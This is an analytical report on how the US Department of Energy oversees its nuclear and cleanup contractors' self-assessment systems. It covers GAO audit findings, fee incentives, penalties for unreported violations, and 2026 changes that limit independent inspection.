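At Idaho, the field office declared that the contractor's system provided evidence that people were working safely and in compliance with requirements. The same document reported that the number and severity of abnormal events, including a serious violation of hazardous energy control, showed a need for more discipline in operations. Both statements could be true, but the office did not explain why these events did not change its conclusion about safety and compliance.

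Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Idaho contractor recorded 15 radiological events, most of them during routine work. In some, people did not wear the devices that measure their radiation dose, and in others they ignored the boundaries around radiological areas. A federal official at the site saw this as an example of how an assurance system can expose a trend, but GAO pointed out that the problem had occurred 15 times before anyone identified the trend. The Idaho system was effective if it only had to notice the pattern eventually, but not if it had to stop the pattern early. The field office could have settled the matter in advance by deciding how many similar events should be enough for the contractor to recognize a trend.

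The Hanford field office declared its contractor's system "fully implemented," which does not mean the system worked. The office had also asked the contractor for a formal corrective action plan because of poor work planning and operations. The contractor later reviewed its own root cause evaluations and found that they lacked detail and did not properly support their conclusions, so some corrective actions were inadequate.

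The Los Alamos field office was more cautious, confirming that the contractor had an assurance system but not that the system was effective. In February 2023 it hired an outside firm to evaluate both the system and the office's own oversight, and it included the results in its declaration. The firm concluded that the contractor did not have effective processes for finding significant problems itself and that its metrics were too basic to give much warning of risk. The field office also acknowledged that its oversight had not focused on whether the system was effective.

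N3B's senior managers commissioned their own review that year, five years into the contract. The reviewers found reluctance to enter issues and pressure from management to rank them low. Staff generally saw the assurance system as an obstacle to their work.

Also in 2023, N3B discovered that its training and qualification program had broken down across three nuclear facilities. Workers were not properly qualified for some of their tasks, including handling nuclear materials. The resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and environmental cleanup by 90 days, and some lower-priority work by almost 30 more. A field office official saw the stoppage as a sign that the assurance system was working poorly. That seems right, since a working system should have caught missing qualifications long before they affected three facilities. But the contractor found the breakdown itself, so the system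 may have been better in 2023 than in the years when nobody noticed.

### What headquarters knew

Environmental Management's headquarters was supposed to check whether the field offices were overseeing their contractors well, but it had not carried out its planned assessments since 2020. Officials drew up no annual schedules from 2020 to 2023 and did not carry out those they prepared from 2024 onward. The 2024 and 2025 schedules included reviews of the field offices' declarations. Officials had requested the 2021 and 2022 declarations in April 2023, but told GAO they were unsure when or how they would formally assess them.

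They had spent their time on required reviews before nuclear facilities started or restarted, and on helping field offices that lacked staff or expertise. This work was probably useful, but nobody at headquarters was checking the offices' judgments at the time. Headquarters was also short of staff, with 39 percent of its positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2025.

Its officials also saw very little of what the assurance systems recorded. They did not collect data from the systems or track it across sites. Their own tracking system held 64 issues from all the cleanup sites for 2024 and 2025 combined, and none concerned Idaho. The Hanford contractor in GAO's sample recorded more than 4,600 over about the same period. Headquarters does not need to track every minor issue, but officials could not explain how they had chosen the 64 beyond seeking a "proper mix."

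They did not know about the 15 radiological events at Idaho until GAO raised them, although the field office said it had sent them a quarterly report that included the events. They also did not know about the concerns that two outside reviews, in 2023 and 2025, had raised about the Los Alamos contractor's system. Instead of data from the systems, they relied partly on briefings about cleanup progress, and two of the three briefings GAO examined did not mention assurance systems.

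Officials told GAO that signs of a good system include finishing work on time and on budget, without stoppages. These are poor substitutes for examining the system. A contractor with untrained workers can stay on schedule for years if nothing goes wrong, and one that finds its workers are untrained and stops work will look worse.

Even if headquarters had collected the data, it would have struggled to compare sites because they ranked issues on different scales. At Idaho the contractor used five levels and the field office used three, while at Los Alamos the contractor used three and the field office four. Hanford's field office, which oversees several contractors, introduced common significance levels and terms across the site in 2022. This was difficult because the contractors disagreed about the terms, but officials said the common system now lets them analyze trends and compare contractors.

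GAO recommended that Environmental Management define effectiveness and set measurable criteria, decide what data it needs and standardize it, carry out its assessments of field offices, and write clear expectations and consequences into contracts. The department agreed to all four recommendations, and GAO lists them as open.

### The 2026 survey

In March 2026 EFCOG surveyed contractor and federal staff across the department about assurance systems. According to GAO, 62 percent of the contractor respondents considered their systems "effective," while 67 percent of the federal respondents generally considered them only "somewhat effective." Thirty-nine percent of the federal respondents wanted clearer expectations for oversight, such as criteria for a well-performing system.

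These percentages come from only 37 contractor staff, a quarter of those EFCOG asked, and 24 federal staff, 41 percent of those asked. The 39 percent is therefore about nine federal staff. The contractor staff came mostly from EFCOG's member companies, and the federal staff were the companies' contacts, so neither group represents everyone who works with these systems. But their answers agree with what GAO and DNFSB's staff found, that federal officials lack criteria and would like some.

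### Two things a field office could measure

Officials warned GAO that numbers can be misleading. For example, if the department rewarded contractors for the number of assessments they did, they might do more of them but do them less well. A more useful approach is to check a sample of the contractor's work and compare the result with a standard chosen in advance. The contractor at Hanford has already taken the first step, checking a sample of its work.

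In January 2024 it reviewed 33 issues from its two highest significance levels and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or 39 percent. If the reviewers picked the 33 at random, the share among all such issues could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.39 × 0.61/33) ≈ 0.085,

where p is the share found and n is the size of the sample. Going about two of these units (17 percentage points) either way gives a range of 23 to 56 percent. A slightly better method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives 25 to 56 percent.

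That range is wide, but it would be enough for many decisions. Suppose the field office had decided beforehand that a contractor could mishandle at most 10 percent of its most serious issues. If the true share were 10 percent, a random sample of 33 would contain 13 or more mishandled issues less than once in 100,000 tries, so the contractor would clearly have failed. If the limit had been 40 percent, the sample could not have settled the question. Even a sample ten times as large, with the same share mishandled, would narrow the range only to about 34 to 45 percent, which still includes 40 percent.

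GAO does not report how the reviewers chose the issues. If they picked ones that looked suspicious, the true share may be well below 25 percent. The 13 cases also include documentation faults, so some of the underlying hazards may have been fixed.

This kind of check covers only the issues that the contractor recorded. To find out how many the contractor missed, a field office needs a list of problems that somebody else found independently. In a hypothetical example, a contractor's log contains 1,500 problems, and an outside team that inspects the site without looking at the log finds 60. Of those 60, 45 are already in the log.

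The contractor had recorded 45 of the 60 problems the outsiders found, or 75 percent. If those 60 are typical of all the problems at the site, the log is about 75 percent complete. The site would then have about 1,500 ÷ 0.75 = 2,000 problems, of which about 500 are missing from the log. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With a sample this small, the 95 percent range for the log's completeness is 63 to 84 percent.

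The estimate is likely to be too high, because the contractor and the outsiders tend to miss the same problems. Both can easily find a leaking pipe beside a main corridor, but both may miss a shortcut that a night crew takes when nobody is watching. Suppose the site has another 1,000 problems that neither team can see. The real total is then 3,000, and the log is only 50 percent complete. The outsiders would still find 60 problems, 45 of them in the log, and calculate 75 percent.

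The error can also go the other way if the outside team deliberately inspects places that the contractor has neglected. The team also has to compare its findings with the log as it stood before the inspection, because the contractor could otherwise add problems once it knew where the inspectors were going.

Field offices already have some of the data for this comparison. The Hanford office, for example, keeps its own list of the contractor's issues, but GAO does not report how many of them are also in the contractor's log. The comparison would be informative only for issues that federal staff found on their own. If staff mostly accompany the contractor's assessors or work from its reports, as they did at Y-12 before the break-in, nearly everything they find will already be in the log, and even a poor log will look almost complete.

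## What a contractor gains or loses by reporting a problem

Even if a field office could measure how well an assurance system works, the measurement would change little unless the contractor had a reason to care about it. The department can give the contractor that reason through the fee the department pays and the penalties it imposes for breaking safety rules.

### How the department sets the fee

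All three cleanup contracts in GAO's 2026 audit reimburse the contractor's allowable costs and let it earn fees. The government generally bears the risk of cost overruns under such contracts, so the contractor's gain or loss depends mostly on the fee. Some contracts offer a base fee plus an award amount for good work. Others start with a negotiated fee and adjust it by a formula that compares actual costs with a target.

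Officials often write the criteria into a yearly Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan. Objective criteria cover cost, schedule and technical results, such as demolishing a building by a given date. Officials use subjective criteria where they think objective ones are not feasible, as in safety, quality assurance and program management.

N3B, the cleanup contractor at Los Alamos, could earn up to $17.4 million in fees for fiscal 2024, of which $5.2 million depended on subjective criteria. According to ExchangeMonitor's *EM contractors at WIPP, Los Alamos earn most of ’24 fee* (2024), the company earned $13.7 million, including 82 percent of the subjective part, up from 72 percent the year before. Officials credited it with finishing a cleanup project and told it to improve its communication with the field office and its oversight of subcontractors.

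A contractor can also gain a contract extension. The department had just exercised the final two-year option on N3B's ten-year contract. If the available fee stayed at the fiscal 2024 level, those two years would be worth up to about $35 million in fees, more than any single year's rating could add or take away. ExchangeMonitor gives no reason for the extension, so it is unclear how much the ratings influenced it.

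The Office of Science gives each of its laboratories yearly letter grades on eight goals. Three concern research, and five concern management and operations, including safety, business systems and security. The research grades determine what share of the available fee the contractor earns, and poor operations grades reduce that share. The assurance system has no grade of its own, so officials have to reflect their opinion of it in a broader one.

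### Where assurance work enters the rating

In a March 2021 memorandum, Environmental Management told its field offices to focus incentive fees for assurance work on clearly defined outcomes, such as whether the system was controlling the work and managing risks. But GAO found no clear expectations or criteria for assurance work in the three contracts it examined for fiscal 2022 through 2024.

| Cleanup contract | Where officials counted assurance work | Fee that depended partly on it |
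|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Within quality assurance or program management | $1 million in fiscal 2022, $5.2 million in 2023, $2 million in 2024 |
| Los Alamos | Within quality assurance or management | About $278,000 in fiscal 2022, for the management category |
| Hanford | In the ratings that all federal agencies keep on their contractors | None before fiscal 2025 |

These sums are small compared with the contracts. The Idaho contract averaged about $430 million a year, so the $1 million, which also covered things other than assurance, was about 0.2 percent of that. The Los Alamos amount was about 0.13 percent of N3B's average annual funding.

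The Idaho field office at least used a formula that gave assurance work its own weight within the category. At Los Alamos, the documents did not show how much of the fee depended on assurance rather than on management or quality in general, so a contractor there could not have worked out how much a better assurance system would add to its fee.

Both offices withheld some fee in these years, but GAO found no evidence that poor assurance work was a reason. The Los Alamos documents did not explain the withholding in detail, so assurance work may have been an unrecorded factor. But Idaho's contracting officers did not recall ever rating assurance work below satisfactory, and those at Los Alamos and Hanford did not recall lowering a rating because of it.

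At Los Alamos, the fiscal 2023 fee decision listed better participation in the assurance system, and progress in resolving its issues, as a strength. In the same year, the review that N3B's senior managers had commissioned found that the system was less mature than expected and that management had not adequately embraced it as a tool for improving performance. GAO regards the two as contradictory, although a weak system can improve and still be weak. But the reviewers also reported pressure from managers to rank issues low, which is hard to reconcile with calling the system a strength. GAO does not report whether the officials who decided the fee had seen the review.

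Hanford's contract gained a new fee in fiscal 2025. Officials told GAO that the fee covered assurance work, but GAO found no mention of that work in the fee language. Los Alamos added "fee gates" the same year, which are minimum thresholds that the contractor, N3B, must meet to be able to earn part of its fee.

Officials gave GAO several reasons for not tying consequences in the contracts to contractors' assurance systems. Headquarters staff thought that judging a system was subjective and that requiring contractors to have one was enough. One contracting officer had other priorities. The objection about subjectivity is weak, because the department already bases fees on subjective judgments of safety and management. The department agreed to review its contracts and identify "any appropriate changes," which does not commit it to adding consequences.

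Weapons contractors had a similar problem a decade earlier. In a 2013 audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that NNSA had not clearly defined how the measurements in an assurance system related to those that determined the contractor's fee. NNSA and contractor staff told the auditors that the two sets of measurements should be linked. At the one site where the auditors tested this, several assurance measurements related to a single measurement in the performance plan, but nobody had defined how to combine them. For example, a contractor might track late repairs, overdue inspections and repeat faults, while the plan rates only "maintenance." If late repairs fell but repeat faults rose, officials could justify either a higher or a lower rating.

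NNSA's reviewers missed this in the affirmation reviews because they had no criteria for checking whether the measurements were linked. The auditors suggested that NNSA state its expectations for linking them, and NNSA agreed to address this in later reforms.

### Penalties and credit for reporting

The department can also fine contractors for violating its nuclear safety rules, under Part 820 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or its worker safety rules, under Part 851. The penalties apply to contractors whose liability for nuclear accidents the government covers under the Price-Anderson Act, and to their subcontractors and suppliers. The department's enforcement director starts a case with a preliminary notice of violation. The contractor can pay, admit the violation but argue for a smaller penalty, or deny the violation.

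The department's enforcement policy for nuclear safety is published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The policy's most important goal is to get contractors to find and report violations before the department does. The base penalty is 100 percent of the legal maximum for Level I violations, which involve actual or high potential harm to workers or the public. It is 50 percent for Level II violations, which show a significant lack of care, and 10 percent for Level III violations, which are less serious but more than minor. The department may cut the base penalty by up to half if the contractor finds the violation and promptly reports it. It may cut up to another half for thorough correction, or add up to half for slow or minimal correction.

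Contractors can voluntarily report violations above certain thresholds of significance to the Noncompliance Tracking System. A violation below those thresholds counts as reported if the contractor records it as a violation in its own system and the department has access to the record. The violations that staff at four contractors logged as suggestions or optional improvements would therefore probably earn no credit for reporting. A contractor also loses the credit if the department later finds that the record significantly mischaracterized the problem.

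FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the similar policy for worker safety, which is stricter about late discovery. A contractor that finds a nuclear safety violation through its own monitoring can normally get a reduction even if it missed earlier chances to find it, but with a worker safety violation it can lose the reduction for missing those chances.

The worker safety policy also covers incorrect information. The department generally takes no action if a contractor corrects a mistake before the department has relied on the information or questioned it, but normally acts if the correction comes later. This sensibly encourages contractors to correct errors quickly, but they may have only days to do so if an official is using their data to plan inspections.

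### What one violation would cost

Suppose workers at a cleanup site skip a required check of a radiation alarm, and the department classes this as a Level II violation of nuclear safety rules lasting one day. The base penalty is $131,307, half the maximum of $262,614 per violation per day listed in the department's Federal Register table. That maximum was set in 2025 and still applies, because a government shutdown prevented collection of the inflation data needed to update it and the White House budget office told agencies to keep using the 2025 figures.

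| What the contractor does | Adjustment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Finds it, reports it promptly and corrects it very thoroughly | −50% and −50% | $0 |
| Finds it, reports it promptly and corrects it adequately | −50% | $65,654 |
| Leaves the department to find it, then corrects it adequately | None | $131,307 |
| Leaves the department to find it, then corrects it slowly | +50% | $196,961 |
| Knows about it for ten days, says nothing, then corrects it adequately | Ten daily penalties | $1,313,070 |

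The table uses the largest adjustments and the strictest daily count that the policy allows, and the department can choose smaller ones. It can also drop the penalty when a contractor promptly reports and corrects a violation that was neither willful nor a repeat. The maximum penalty for a serious worker safety violation is $121,876 a day.

The credit for reporting in this example is $65,654. N3B would lose about the same amount if officials lowered its subjective rating for fiscal 2024 by 1.3 percentage points, since each point of the $5.2 million was worth $52,000. The department decides award fees separately from nuclear safety penalties, so a contractor that avoids a penalty by reporting a violation could still lose fee for having had it. For a worker safety violation, however, the department may pursue either a civil penalty or a contract fee reduction, but not both, under *923.7002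 Worker safety and health*, a section of its purchasing rules.

Now suppose a manager expects that reporting the skipped check would cost one point of fee, or $52,000, and bring no penalty. Staying silent costs nothing unless the department finds out, in which case the company pays $131,307 for each day of the violation. Counting only these costs, silence is cheaper for a one-day violation if the chance of discovery is below about 40 percent (52,000 ÷ 131,307). For a ten-day violation, the chance must be below about 4 percent. In this example, the number of days matters much more than the 50 percent credit.

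This leaves out several reasons to report. Hiding a violation could cost the contractor far more of its fee once officials found out, and it could lead to an accident. Employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can also face criminal charges. But the staff who decide how to record an issue may never think about penalties and may just want to avoid a week of causal analysis.

### How often the department uses penalties

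*Fall EFCOG Joint QA/ISM/CAS Meeting*, a slide presentation by Holman and Miller, two of the department's enforcement directors, gives a total of 15 closed cases for fiscal 2024, covering worker safety, nuclear safety and security. Eight ended in preliminary notices of violation, two in consent orders or settlements, and five in enforcement letters, which carry no penalty. By comparison, each of the nine contractors in the department's 2024 study recorded at least 1,000 issues a year, though most were minor.

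Many of the cases followed accidents, such as falls, a heat illness and finger amputations. The department generally gives no credit for self-reporting when an accident exposes a violation that the contractor could have found earlier. So the credit mostly helps with violations that have not hurt anyone, which may seldom lead to a penalty anyway. The slides do not show whether the number of cases is low because the department rightly lets off contractors that report and correct their violations, as its policy allows, or because it misses many violations.

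The enforcement office does sometimes act on a weak assurance system. After plutonium escaped from a sealed work enclosure at Los Alamos in January 2022, the office cited Triad National Security, which runs the weapons laboratory, partly for failing to find and correct problems before they led to the accident. In August 2024 it notified the Hanford contractor in GAO's audit that it would investigate fire suppression systems that had gone without required maintenance between 2021 and 2023. The field office had declared that contractor's assurance system effective for 2021 and 2022. An investigation doesn't establish guilt, but the people who rated the contractor should at least have known what the enforcement staff were looking into.

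### Nonprofit operators

For contracts signed on or after August 8, 2005, the civil penalties a university or other nonprofit faces for nuclear safety violations cannot exceed the fees the department pays it in a year. Congress introduced this cap to replace an exemption for certain named contractors and nonprofit educational institutions, which the nuclear safety policy still describes. The worker safety policy has a similar cap for certain contractors named in law, which counts civil penalties and contract penalties together.

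Suppose a nonprofit earns a yearly fee of $1 million and commits the ten-day violation in the table. It would pay at most $1 million of the $1,313,070 penalty, and nothing more for further violations that year. A cap makes sense for an institution with little profit to lose, but it weakens the daily penalty in the cases where it would otherwise deter most.

The department can still issue a notice of violation, which normally requires a written reply saying what the operator has corrected and when it will comply. In fiscal 2024 Stanford University, which runs the SLAC physics laboratory in California, received a preliminary notice after an electrical accident injured someone at the laboratory. Holman and Miller give no penalty amounts. A university may care more about the notice than the money, though nobody seems to have measured this.

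### Ranking issues too low or too high

Officials at one Environmental Management field office told GAO that a contractor had ranked an issue lower than they thought it deserved. Headquarters and field officials also said contractors have a vested interest in presenting favorable measurements and may filter out unfavorable ones.

The same field office had seen a different contractor rank an issue too high, which the officials considered a waste of resources. So contractors do not always err in their own favor. A contractor might rank an issue high out of caution or because its criteria are broad. The contractor at the Nevada weapons site did so deliberately to make staff look for causes. Ranking an issue too high leads to an unnecessary analysis, but ranking it too low is more worrying because the issue may never be analyzed.

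The nuclear safety policy gives contractors another reason to keep quiet about small problems. The department does not normally act on isolated minor violations, but it may treat several related ones as a single Level III violation, including when they all come from the same assessment. A thorough assessor who records twenty related faults therefore exposes the contractor to a Level III violation that it would avoid if a careless assessor noticed only two. The rule is reasonable, since twenty related faults may well be a serious problem. The department may also choose not to issue a notice if the contractor found and reported the faults promptly.

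### Paying for numbers

A simple example illustrates the officials' warning against rewarding the number of assessments. A contractor with 4,000 hours a year for assessments could do 100 assessments of 40 hours each or 200 of 20 hours each. If the department pays for each assessment, the second plan earns twice as much for the same hours of work. One contractor instead cut the number of its assessments to focus on quality, and its field office agreed with the change.

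A fee based on the share of problems that the contractor finds itself would also be easy to exploit. A contractor that found 80 of its 100 recorded problems could raise its share from 80 to 90 percent (180 of 200) by adding 100 trivial entries, such as missing labels. Paying for fewer recorded problems would be worse, since the contractor could earn the fee by recording fewer of the problems it finds.

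Environmental Management's headquarters officials also told GAO that raw numbers lack context and that assessment results describe only one moment. Officials at one field office cared more about how contractors use their measurements than about whether the numbers are good or bad. These are fair objections to paying contractors based on a count, but they don't rule out measurement. How contractors use their measurements is also a vague criterion, and a contractor could meet it by holding meetings about its charts.

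The department could instead tie payment to accuracy. Some Environmental Management contracts let it withhold payment if a fault in a contractor's business system materially affects officials' ability to rely on its information. GAO gives this as an example of a contract mechanism the office could consider for assurance systems. For issues management, officials could recheck a random sample of closed issues and withhold fee if the contractor had mishandled too many. The contractor would then lose money for recording a problem badly rather than for reporting it, but it could still leave problems out of its records.

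### Testing whether the numbers mislead

Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the number of issues the Hanford contractor recorded fell by 30 percent, from 2,734 to 1,908, while the number the field office tracked for the contractor fell by only about 8 percent. The site may have become safer, the contractor may have done less work, or staff may have stopped entering some problems. The counts alone cannot show why the numbers fell, which supports the officials' argument.

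Comparing the log with an outside inspection each year could show whether a drop in reports reflects fewer problems or less reporting. Suppose inspectors found that the log contained 75 percent of the site's problems in fiscal 2024. The site would have had about 3,650 problems that year. If the log was still 75 percent complete a year later, problems fell to about 2,540. If it was only 50 percent complete, problems rose to about 3,820 even though reports fell. Because the contractor and the inspectors may miss the same problems, the estimated change between years would be more reliable than either year's total.

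The department could test whether paying for a number distorts it by adding the payment at some sites first and having outsiders check the same things at all of them. If the number improved at the paid sites but the outsiders' results did not, the officials would be right to distrust it. A small effect would be hard to detect, because there are only 15 cleanup sites and they do very different work.

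Some of the data already exist in the safety reports that contractors send to Environmental Management, which include measurements such as whether contractors finished assessments on time and how good those assessments were. One field official thought many of these measurements would apply across sites if the office standardized them. Headquarters had not used the reports for oversight, but in fiscal 2026 it asked the field offices how they and their contractors were using them.

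## Outside inspection and the case for reducing it

The Department of Energy needs inspectors who look for problems themselves so that it can compare a contractor's log with an outside inspection. Its Office of Enterprise Assessments does most of that work. On August 5, 2026, the department approved Order 227.1B, a new version of the order that governs the office. It requires inspectors to avoid repeating work that contractors already do through their assurance systems.

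### What Enterprise Assessments may inspect

The office may inspect almost any of the department's sites, nuclear construction projects and organizations, including headquarters. Its inspectors examine contractors' assurance systems and the federal officials who oversee them, and judge both against laws, directives, contracts and the site's own procedures. The order requires federal managers to give inspectors access to sites, and an attachment to the order requires the same of contractors once it is in their contracts.

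The order gives priority to the greatest potential risks, such as high-hazard nuclear operations, weapons-usable material, classified information and widely connected computer networks. A poor safety record or repeated incidents can also prompt an inspection. According to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025), five groups of its specialists review the department's performance each year, using their own inspections as well as reports from the Inspector General, GAO and the Safety Board. The office's divisions then propose and justify inspections at each site.

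The inspectors must coordinate their schedule with the program and field offices. If a manager objects to a date, the dispute can go as high as the Deputy Secretary. The inspectors announce most inspections in advance, but they can give little or no notice when they need to see how a site normally performs. In fiscal 2025 they reported on six limited-notice security tests.

### What a finding obliges a site to do

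The order defines a finding as a deficiency that warrants a high level of management attention. The contractor must prepare corrective actions for it and track them to completion in its own issues management system. So if inspectors find that a contractor closes issues without fixing them, the contractor tracks the correction of that finding in the same system. Lesser deficiencies go there too. Sites may ignore "opportunities for improvement", which are only suggestions. The office's safety inspectors made 135 of them in fiscal 2025.

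The rules are stricter when inspectors find an imminent danger or a major security weakness. They must tell the responsible federal manager as soon as possible and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. The contractor must act at once to reduce the danger and, within five working days, report what it has done. The order does not give inspectors the power to stop work, though some contracts, such as Oak Ridge's, let any department employee stop it.

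### What changed in August 2026

The new order made the office more independent in one respect. In January 2026 the Department of Energy had amended the previous version, 227.1A, to place Enterprise Assessments under the Office of Management, whose director could then assign it additional subjects. Under 227.1B the office reports directly to the Office of the Secretary, and only the Secretary can assign it additional subjects.

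The biggest change is that the inspectors may no longer duplicate a topic that federal staff or the contractor assessed in the previous 12 months or plan to assess in the next 12. If a contractor reviewed its fire protection program every two years, the program would always be within 12 months of its last review or its next one, so the restriction would always apply to fire protection at that site.

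The order also bars the inspectors from duplicating "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems." Those systems cover safety, security, cybersecurity and emergency management, so the ban, read literally, would rule out nearly everything the office inspects.

The department probably does not mean the rule to work that way, since the same order still requires the office to evaluate assurance systems. If another assessment overlaps with a planned inspection, the inspectors may examine "material concerns" about whether that assessment was adequate. They could also argue that watching a job themselves does not duplicate a contractor's check of the same job. Much depends on the meaning of "duplicate," which the department has not defined.

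The risk is that inspectors will need evidence that a self-assessment was poor before they can check its findings. At Sandia, safety staff found many weaknesses that managers had missed seven months earlier. The new rule would not have applied to those staff, who worked for the contractor, but the same check by federal inspectors would have fallen within the 12-month window. Because the managers' results were favorable, there might have been little written evidence to raise a material concern.

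The department also dropped the requirement that Enterprise Assessments follow up on its findings. Under 227.1A, the office had to verify that the corrections for selected findings had worked and confirm that the site had closed those findings. It could also review a site's correction plan on its own initiative and take a disagreement about a correction to the Deputy Secretary. Under 227.1B, it may comment on a plan only when the responsible manager asks.

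The office must still notify program heads when a site has not resolved a finding well or on time, but it now has fewer ways to find out. Federal managers have to give it information about corrections only in cases of imminent danger or major vulnerability, although contractors must still supply this information to support an inspection.

This seems the more harmful change, because there was recent evidence that follow-up was needed. In its 2022 review of emergency management, the office found that weapons and cleanup sites had adequately resolved only about half of its earlier findings. Its year-end report for fiscal 2025, published eight months before the new order, still described corrections of its emergency management findings as not consistently timely or effective.

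### Who can enter, who can compel and who can only recommend

The other outside checkers get their access from laws, which the department cannot rewrite as it can its own orders.

| Body | Where it sits | Access | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Assessments | Headquarters, outside line management | Department order and contract terms | A correction plan for each finding; its enforcement staff can also propose penalties |
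| Inspector General | Inside the department, but also reports to Congress | Department records, under the Inspector General Act | Documents from contractors, by subpoena |
| GAO | Works for Congress | Agency records, by law | Records, by suing an agency or, in some cases, by subpoena to a contractor |
| Safety Board | Separate federal agency | Defense nuclear facilities, their staff and information, by law | Testimony and documents, by subpoena, and a public reply to its formal recommendations |

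The Inspector General, GAO and the Safety Board can demand information, but none of them can order a contractor to fix a fault. They depend on the department to act on their advice. In *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2024), the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the department had not fully addressed 30 percent of the 73 cybersecurity recommendations it had received the year before. NNSA took more than nine years to write the guidance on assurance systems that GAO asked for in 2015.

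Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reports that the Safety Board now lacks a quorum, which further weakens its power to recommend. A campaign appeal, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), put the board's membership in August 2026 at one out of five, too few to issue formal recommendations. The board's staff can still inspect and write reports.

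The Board also has trouble getting the prompt and unfettered access to facilities and staff that the Secretary must give it by law. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, the Board reported that the department had denied it access to large numbers of draft safety directives, among other things (DNFSB 2026). It had asked the Secretary in April to settle the matter by May 30, and he had not replied. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) adds that the Board accused the department of breaking a 2022 agreement meant to settle the Board's right to documents and interviews. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against weapons work at the laboratory, describes a March 2026 memorandum in which senior officials told field staff to withhold certain kinds of information.

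The Board would need some of the withheld material to check a contractor's own account. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), a report on the Nevada test site, lists schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases among the withheld records. Without the schedules, an inspector can't choose which dangerous job to watch, and without the databases it is hard to tell whether the contractor recorded what went wrong. The Board has not obtained these records despite its legal right of access.

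### How much inspection there is

Enterprise Assessments issued 64 oversight reports in fiscal 2025: 21 on physical security, 18 on cybersecurity, and 25 on nuclear safety, worker safety or emergency management. Hanford and Y-12 each had five. Among the science laboratories, Oak Ridge had three and Argonne two. Fermilab, Jefferson Lab and SLAC are not among the listed locations, though seven focused security assessments have no location listed. A physics laboratory can evidently go a year or more without a visit from these inspectors, which fits a policy of going where the hazards are greatest.

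The office seems to inspect less than it did a decade ago. ExchangeMonitor's *EA's FY15 Overview Outlines DOE Security Performance Strengths, Weaknesses* (2016) gives figures for fiscal 2015 that add up to at least 93 assessments, including 42 of nuclear and worker safety. The two years may be counted differently, since one report can cover several assessments, but the gap in safety work is wide. The office mentions "significantly reduced federal staffing" as a difficulty in 2025.

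Its enforcement staff concluded 18 cases in fiscal 2025, up from 15 the year before. Formal notices of violation fell from eight to four, while enforcement letters, which carry no penalty, rose from five to ten. The office attributes the rise in investigations and outcomes to more significant safety and security events.

### The case for relying more on contractors

With 64 reports a year, Enterprise Assessments can see only a small part of what happens at the department's sites, while contractors are there every day. If inspectors skip subjects that somebody competent has just examined, they can spend their time on subjects that nobody has examined, and the department would learn more. Overlapping inspections also take a contractor's safety experts, who may be the people best able to find the next hazard, off their normal work to escort visitors and find documents.

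Inspection can also push contractors to prove compliance when they should be managing risk. A small physics laboratory and a plutonium facility may have to meet the same requirement, though it matters far more at one than the other. The best support for this argument is the inspectors' own 2025 report, in which their cybersecurity specialists complained that federal requirements still focus on compliance instead of risk, which increases the burden of applying the same rules to widely varied programs. They have little reason to exaggerate that burden, since checking compliance is their job.

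Several reforms have rested on such arguments. At NNSA's Kansas City plant, a pilot gave the contractor more responsibility for overseeing itself, and its supporters claimed savings. The plant makes nonnuclear parts for weapons, so savings there might not carry over to a site that handles plutonium. In 2010 the department began a wider reform of its safety and security directives, and GAO objected in 2012 that the department had not established the costs and benefits. In 2015 a commission on the national laboratories criticized the department's oversight as burdensome. Its criticism is a reason to take the complaint seriously but does not settle how large the burden is or which inspections cause it.

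When DOE announced new directives in August 2026, it cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others, who had found its rules needlessly complex. It gave no figures for cost or staff time. GAO has also made many recommendations for stronger oversight, and reviewers who want simpler rules may not want fewer inspections.

The DOE's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape* bases the case for reducing inspection on the laboratories' purpose, which is to give scientists the authority and flexibility to do their work. Weapons laboratories also want speed. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), the deputy director of operations at Los Alamos said the review was about how to "accelerate mission delivery." Speed is a legitimate goal, but it differs from removing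 duplicate inspections, and pursuing it could also lead the department to drop inspections that find problems.

Some of the burden may come from the contractors themselves. In the department's 2024 study of issues management, most of the nine contractors required more paperwork for minor issues than the department did. Cutting federal inspections would not remove that extra paperwork.

The department could test the case for fewer inspections by recording what each one costs and what it finds. At Los Alamos, the cleanup contractor N3B does about $210 million of work a year, and in 2023 a breakdown in its training held up some of that work for 90 days. If a tenth of the work stopped, the loss would be about $5 million (210 × 0.1 × 90/365). If each inspection takes up $300,000 of the contractor's staff time, an inspection program would pay for itself by preventing one such stoppage in every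 17 visits. The $300,000 and the tenth are invented, and the department has published no real figures to replace them, so both sides are arguing from impressions.

Self-assessment can also fail in ways that only an outsider is likely to notice. In 2024 the Inspector General reported that four of six sites had not fully adopted federal cybersecurity controls issued more than four years earlier. More than 80 percent of the 101 systems tested were running under outdated requirements, which contractors were also using to assess themselves. A contractor could assess itself carefully and honestly against those requirements and still miss problems the newer controls were meant to address.

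### The Office of Nuclear Energy's own rules

Since August 2025, the Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversees Idaho National Laboratory, has used its own versions of the oversight policy and the two main oversight orders in place of the department-wide ones for the facilities it is responsible for. Its responsibilities now include privately designed test reactors, some outside the laboratories, as well as the work of its laboratory contractor.

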